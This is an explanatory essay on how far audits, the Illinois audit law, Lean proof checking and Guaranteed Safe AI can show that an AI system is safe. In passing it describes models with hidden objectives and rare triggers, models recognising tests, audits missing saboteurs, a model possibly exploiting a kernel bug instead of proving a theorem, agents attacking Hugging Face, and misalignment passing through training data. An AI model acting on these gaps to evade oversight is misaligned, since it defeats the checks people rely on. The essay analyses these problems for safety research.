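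Suppose that all 2,100 conversations in an audit the size of Anthropic's were clean. The limit would be 3/2,100, or 1 in 700, which would still allow about 1.4 million failures in a billion similar conversations. It is also too optimistic if the conversations aren't independent, if the model recognises some of them as tests, or if the judge misses failures:

| Assumption | Conversations that count | Upper limit on the failure rate |
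|---|---|---|
| All are independent and judged correctly | 2,100 | 1 in 700 |
| The three from each starting instruction always turn out alike | 700 | 1 in 233 |
| 43% reveal nothing, because the model recognised a test | 1,197 | 1 in 399 |
| The judge misses half of all failures | 1,050 | 1 in 350 |
| All three problems at once | About 200 | 1 in 67 |

The 43% figure is for Mythos 5.2, and the other assumptions are invented. Even the third row may be too optimistic, because the conversations the model didn't recognise as tests were probably the more ordinary ones.

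The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested. Auditors choose their instructions to provoke bad behaviour, so the failure rate in an audit is not the rate among ordinary users. Treutlein and colleagues give this as the reason their absolute scores aren't meaningful. Tests can also miss behaviours with rare triggers. One AuditBench behaviour is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. A model with this behaviour would pass a million tests in which no user claimed to work at Anthropic. People looking for jailbreaks also choose their prompts deliberately, and one success can be enough for them.

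In an audit for hidden objectives, the number of conversations matters less than how often that kind of audit finds a hidden objective when there is one. Suppose that 5% of models have a hidden objective and that the audit never accuses a model without one. If the audit catches 58.0% of hidden objectives, the best overall rate in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has one from 5% to 2.2%. If it catches 22.2%, the agent's average on the hardest group, the probability falls only to 3.9%.

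### The audits Illinois will require

Developers produce most of this evidence about their own models. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026 made Illinois the first US state to require an outside auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the requirement applies to frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a developer for its first violation and as much as $3 million for any later one.

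The audits are annual and begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The bill, summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, also sets rules on access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

The auditor has to check only whether a developer complies with the law's requirements for a safety framework. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that this means compliance with those requirements. Each large developer must write and publish a framework that covers how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models and governs itself. It can change the framework, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

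This is much like checking an implementation claim, except that the claim is about a company instead of a program. The auditor checks whether the developer has the framework that the law requires and follows it, and doesn't have to search the model for a hidden objective. If the framework required a person to read the highest-scoring conversations from every behavioural audit, as Bowman did, the auditor could check that someone had read them. But if it required only an automated summary, a developer might comply fully by producing the kind of report that missed two of the three saboteurs.

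## Machine-checked proofs: checking the output instead of the model

For some tasks, people can check a model's answer without examining the model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers from an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had been trying to settle since 2002. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. But he was already fairly sure that the Unique Games proof was right, because it came with a version for the proof checker Lean.

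A unique game is a puzzle in which every item needs one of k colours. Each rule links two items so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other, for example "if A is red, B must be blue". It is easy to check whether all the rules can hold at once. In a connected puzzle, you try each of the k colours for one item and follow the rules to all the others. The puzzle is hard when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. For any small ε and δ, if there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from one in which no colouring satisfies more than δ of them. So for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard.

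The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper nearly impossible to read without help from an AI. In messages Aaronson quotes, Moshkovitz complained of irrelevant citations and unclear steps, and called the new code central to the proof "some alien craziness".

### How Lean checks a proof

Certigrad and TorchLean used the language Lean for proofs about training code. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, regardless of what proposed the step.

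A very small theorem shows what the kernel does. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 by repeatedly adding one, and defines addition with two rules:

a + 0 = a

a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1

The first rule makes n + 0 = n true by definition. There is no such rule for 0 + n = n, so it needs a proof:

```
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus n)
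```

The top line is the statement that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. The second line proves the case n = 0. `rfl` means that the two sides are equal by definition, which the kernel confirms with the first rule for addition. The last line proves the case n + 1 and may use the result for n. The proof adds one to both sides of 0 + n = n to get (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1. By the second rule, the left side is the same as 0 + (n + 1), so the result holds for n + 1. Every natural number is either 0 or one more than another, so the two lines cover infinitely many cases. Lean would reject a last line that relied on the result for n + 1 itself, because that argument would be circular.

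If someone submits `rfl` as a proof that 2 + 2 = 5, Lean's kernel works out both sides, gets 4 and 5, and rejects the proof. The result is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote it. The Lean version of the Unique Games proof has far more steps, but the kernel checks them in the same way. Checking the proof doesn't require knowing whether OpenAI's training code was correct, where the weights came from or how the model behaves elsewhere.

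Until recently, writing such proofs took too much work for this to matter much. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, and nobody will read them all. The Economist observes in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) that many AI proofs are too big for people to digest.

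### A false proof that the kernel accepted

The kernel is a program too, and it has had bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel, which could have let someone prove any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after another researcher reported the bug on 28 July.

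Lean users can recheck a proof with an independent kernel, but Kumar's false proof had passed one of these too, nanoda. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt the whole practice. He knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed, and he objects that a second checker is a constant burden that failed here when it was needed. De Moura, who created Lean, replies that the proof passed both programs only because each had a bug, that the two bugs were unrelated, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. The current version of nanoda would presumably have caught the error, so the episode seems a better argument for updating the second checker than for abandoning it.

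Lean's developers have since proved things about the checkers themselves. The main example in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) is con-leche, a kernel written in Lean. Claude wrote both the program and a proof that it is consistent, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof assumes that a version of set theory stronger than the usual axioms is consistent. If so, con-leche's checking method can't accept a proof of a contradiction. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

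The reasoning is circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Thompson's compiler attack on ordinary software involved the same kind of circularity. But a bug in the official kernel would matter only if it affected this particular proof. The developers have also guarded against faults in the software that runs con-leche by translating the kernel into the programming language Rust and proving that the translation follows the same method. A single command now runs a proof through all of these kernels. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians who wanted to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis turned to con-leche when the proof appeared in November.

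A model might look for a bug in the kernel if that is easier than finding a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* accounts for this possibility by putting unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive and recommending the strictest checks for them. Breitner has not yet seen an agent look for a kernel bug without being asked to.

### Whether it is the right theorem

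The kernel can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Most of the remaining human work is making sure that it does.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a mistranslated theorem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but a careless translation into Lean might be "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it without exploiting a bug.

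Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. Suppose a slip in the conditions required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number satisfies both, so the statement would be true because there would be no cases to check. Every kernel would accept a proof of a line or two, and a careless reader might mistake it for a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

For a famous problem, someone may have already checked the formal statement. Mathlib includes statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis that its maintainers have checked, according to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*. For other theorems, an expert has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which can be a lot of reading. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written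 library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

Formal statements also go wrong in practice. A committee of physicists reviewed OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. They think the hard question is which theorem to prove, since a computer can check whether the proof is valid.

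In OpenAI's October release, 290 results came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code matched the papers, and it warned in its release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. A sign error also made GPT-2 produce obscene text in 2019.

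*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and concludes that they are different arguments. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a faulty step. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a reader who wants to learn from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that always works, but a mathematician can still resolve the ambiguities in a particular paper.

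DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, reject the whole approach. They argue, as they did with Alan Perlis in 1979, that a theorem earns belief when people read, criticise and absorb its proof, and they call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution". They have a point about mathematics, because a proof that nobody understands gives mathematicians little to build on. Moshkovitz's struggle with the Unique Games paper is an example. But their 1979 paper was aimed at proofs about programs, where the argument seems weaker. A bank needs it to be true that its cash machine never pays out too much, but nobody hopes to learn anything from the proof.

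### Programs that arrive with a proof

Lean's website shows such a proof for binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part where it could be. The program returns a position, or "none" if the number isn't there. One theorem is that if the list is sorted and the program returns "none" for x, then no entry in the range it searched equals x.

A useless program that always answered "position 0" would also satisfy this theorem, because it would never return "none", the only answer the theorem restricts. A second theorem, that the entry at any position the program returns equals x, would rule that program out. Neither theorem requires speed, so a program that checked every entry in turn would satisfy both, even though it would be very slow on a list of a billion numbers.

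Until recently, gaps like these mattered less than the cost of the proof, which for most software was higher than the cost of living with the bugs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites seL4, a verified operating system core, or kernel (unrelated to Lean's kernel). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a day for each line of code.

Kleppmann expects AI to reverse this because writing proofs is an ideal task for an unreliable model. If the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested how often off-the-shelf language models could write a program and its proof from a formal specification. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust with the Verus verifier, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, which presumably helped, though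 the problems also differed across the three languages. These rates are more than a year old and surely too low for current models. Con-leche is an AI-written program with an AI-written proof, and it is much harder than a benchmark exercise.

Kleppmann argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification, and people have to ask whether the proved property is the one they cared about. He still counts this as progress, because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. That seems right for binary search, where a programmer can read two theorems in a minute and notice what is missing. It is less clear for a payroll system, whose specification would have to include most of the tax code.

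He also suggests that AI could help write the specification, and considers the risk of losing some of the intended meaning in translation manageable. That depends on whether anyone reads the specification. If one model writes the specification, the program and the proof, all three can be consistent while the program still doesn't do what the customer asked.

Verified programs can also have bugs in code that the proofs don't cover. One tester attacked a verified program written in Lean and found two such bugs. The first let an attacker make the program unavailable, and nobody had written a specification that excluded this. The second was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ software that every Lean program runs on.

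### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this idea from programs to what AI systems do in the physical world. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in that model. The guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

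Imagine an AI that designs the controller for a water tank. In the world model, between 0 and 3 litres flow in each minute, and the controller can let out up to 5. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres. The AI proposes a simple rule, which is to open the valve fully whenever the level is above 90 and otherwise keep it closed. The verifier has two cases to check:

- From 90 litres or less, the level is at most 90 + 3 = 93 a minute later.
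- From between 90 and 100 litres, it is at most 100 + 3 − 5 = 98.

So a tank that starts with at most 100 litres never holds more than that. The proof about vancomycin doses had the same structure.

The proposal is attractive because it doesn't rely on understanding or trusting the AI. The two lines of arithmetic would be just as valid if the AI designer were far cleverer than its auditors or were trying to deceive them. The proof covers every minute of every sequence of inflows that the model allows. Testing can't match this, because a thousand clean trials leave room for a failure rate of 1 in 333, and a hidden trigger might never come up in any number of trials. If AI systems become too capable for people to supervise directly, there may be few other ways to get assurance this strong.

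But suppose a storm raises the inflow to 7 litres a minute. Once the level passes 90, the tank gains 7 − 5 = 2 litres a minute even with the valve open, and it soon overflows. This happens despite a valid proof because the proof relied on a world model that was wrong about the inflow.

Critics such as Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, object that the method moves the difficulty into the world model. Nobody has a complete set of rules for physics or biology, and even where the rules are known, somebody has to measure the starting conditions. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but no proof covered the landing itself, which also depended on the hardware and the Martian atmosphere.

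The problem is worst for the dangers that motivate the proposal. Proving that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything harmful would require a world model that can predict what an unfamiliar virus does to a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple bacterial cell. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, all more complicated than that one. Predicting how a piece of writing will affect its readers looks even harder.

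Supporters reply that this objection applies to a version of the proposal that nobody needs. A DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that it never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. This requires comparing strings of letters, without simulating bodies. A data centre could have chips that provably stop working after a certain date unless someone renews their permission. When a quantity is uncertain, engineers can make the model cover a wider range of values. If the tank's designers allow for an inflow of 7 litres a minute, the verifier will reject the 5-litre valve and they will have to fit a bigger one. They can also monitor the inflow and switch to a simpler emergency system when it leaves the modelled range, much as a certifier would want for an aircraft.

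These are good replies for tanks, and probably for power grids. The reply about DNA is weaker than it seems, because a list of known pathogens leaves out any that someone might invent with an AI's help, and those were part of the reason for wanting a guarantee. The narrower proof would still be worth having as protection against the known ones.

Events since 2024 have also strengthened the critics' case in one respect. The verifier looked like a large part of the work then, and AI has since made formal proofs much easier to produce. AI has helped less with showing that a model of the world is accurate, which takes measurements as well as reasoning.

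Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme designed by Dalrymple to build tools for this approach and test them on practical problems such as running an electricity grid. Grids are a sensible choice because engineers already have good models of them and can state many of their limits as numbers.

### Which answers a machine can check

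Much of what people ask of AI has no formal specification at all, and other requests have one for only part of the answer.

| Output | What a checker could establish | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement means what people think it means |
| A program with a proof | It meets its specification for every permitted input | Whatever the specification leaves out |
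| A control action | The modelled system stays within its limits | The real system behaves like the model |
| Advice about medicines | Each combination mentioned agrees with a database | The advice suits this patient |
| A persuasive article | Some of the individual facts are true | The whole does not mislead |
| Open-ended research | The calculations and code are correct | The question was worth asking and the evidence supports the answer |

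Persuasive writing is particularly hard to check because it can mislead with true statements. "Eight people fell ill after taking this drug" may be true, but it gives a very different impression from "eight people in four million". A checker that assessed each fact separately would pass an article made entirely of such sentences.

A developer can sometimes turn an uncheckable request into a checkable one. For example, a company could have a chatbot write a program that looks up in a pharmacist's table whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, with a proof that the program always reports the table's entry, instead of letting the chatbot answer from its weights. The pharmacist would then be responsible for the table, and the answers would depend very little on the model. The company would lose much of the chatbot's flexibility, since a lookup couldn't help a patient who described symptoms in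 their own words.

For agents, the proof may be about the barriers around the model. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most for AI security, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance. This verification aims to rule out specific actions, such as copying data out of a system without permission. An engineer might prove that a sandbox (a closed environment for running untrusted programs) never forwards data to an outside address. The proof would hold whatever the model inside tried, provided that the hardware worked and the model had no other way to get data out, such as persuading a person to carry it.

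### The same model on another task

A valid proof shows almost nothing about the rest of a model's behaviour. The model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture might flatter its users or give dangerous medical advice, and its Lean files would look the same either way.

A correct answer also doesn't show how the model got it. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had submitted correct programs with valid proofs, every checker would have accepted them, and the attack would still have happened. Checking a proof also carries some risk. Buzzard compiled the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete the files on his computer.

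Correct answers can also pass misalignment on to the next model. In the subliminal learning experiments, a student model picked up misalignment from a teacher's maths solutions even though a filter had removed the wrong ones. Nobody has reported the same experiment with Lean proofs, but misalignment might also pass through a proof's arbitrary choices, such as variable names and the order of steps, and the kernel accepts any of them. A company that trains its next model on proofs from the last one should find out how the last one behaves, even if every proof is correct.
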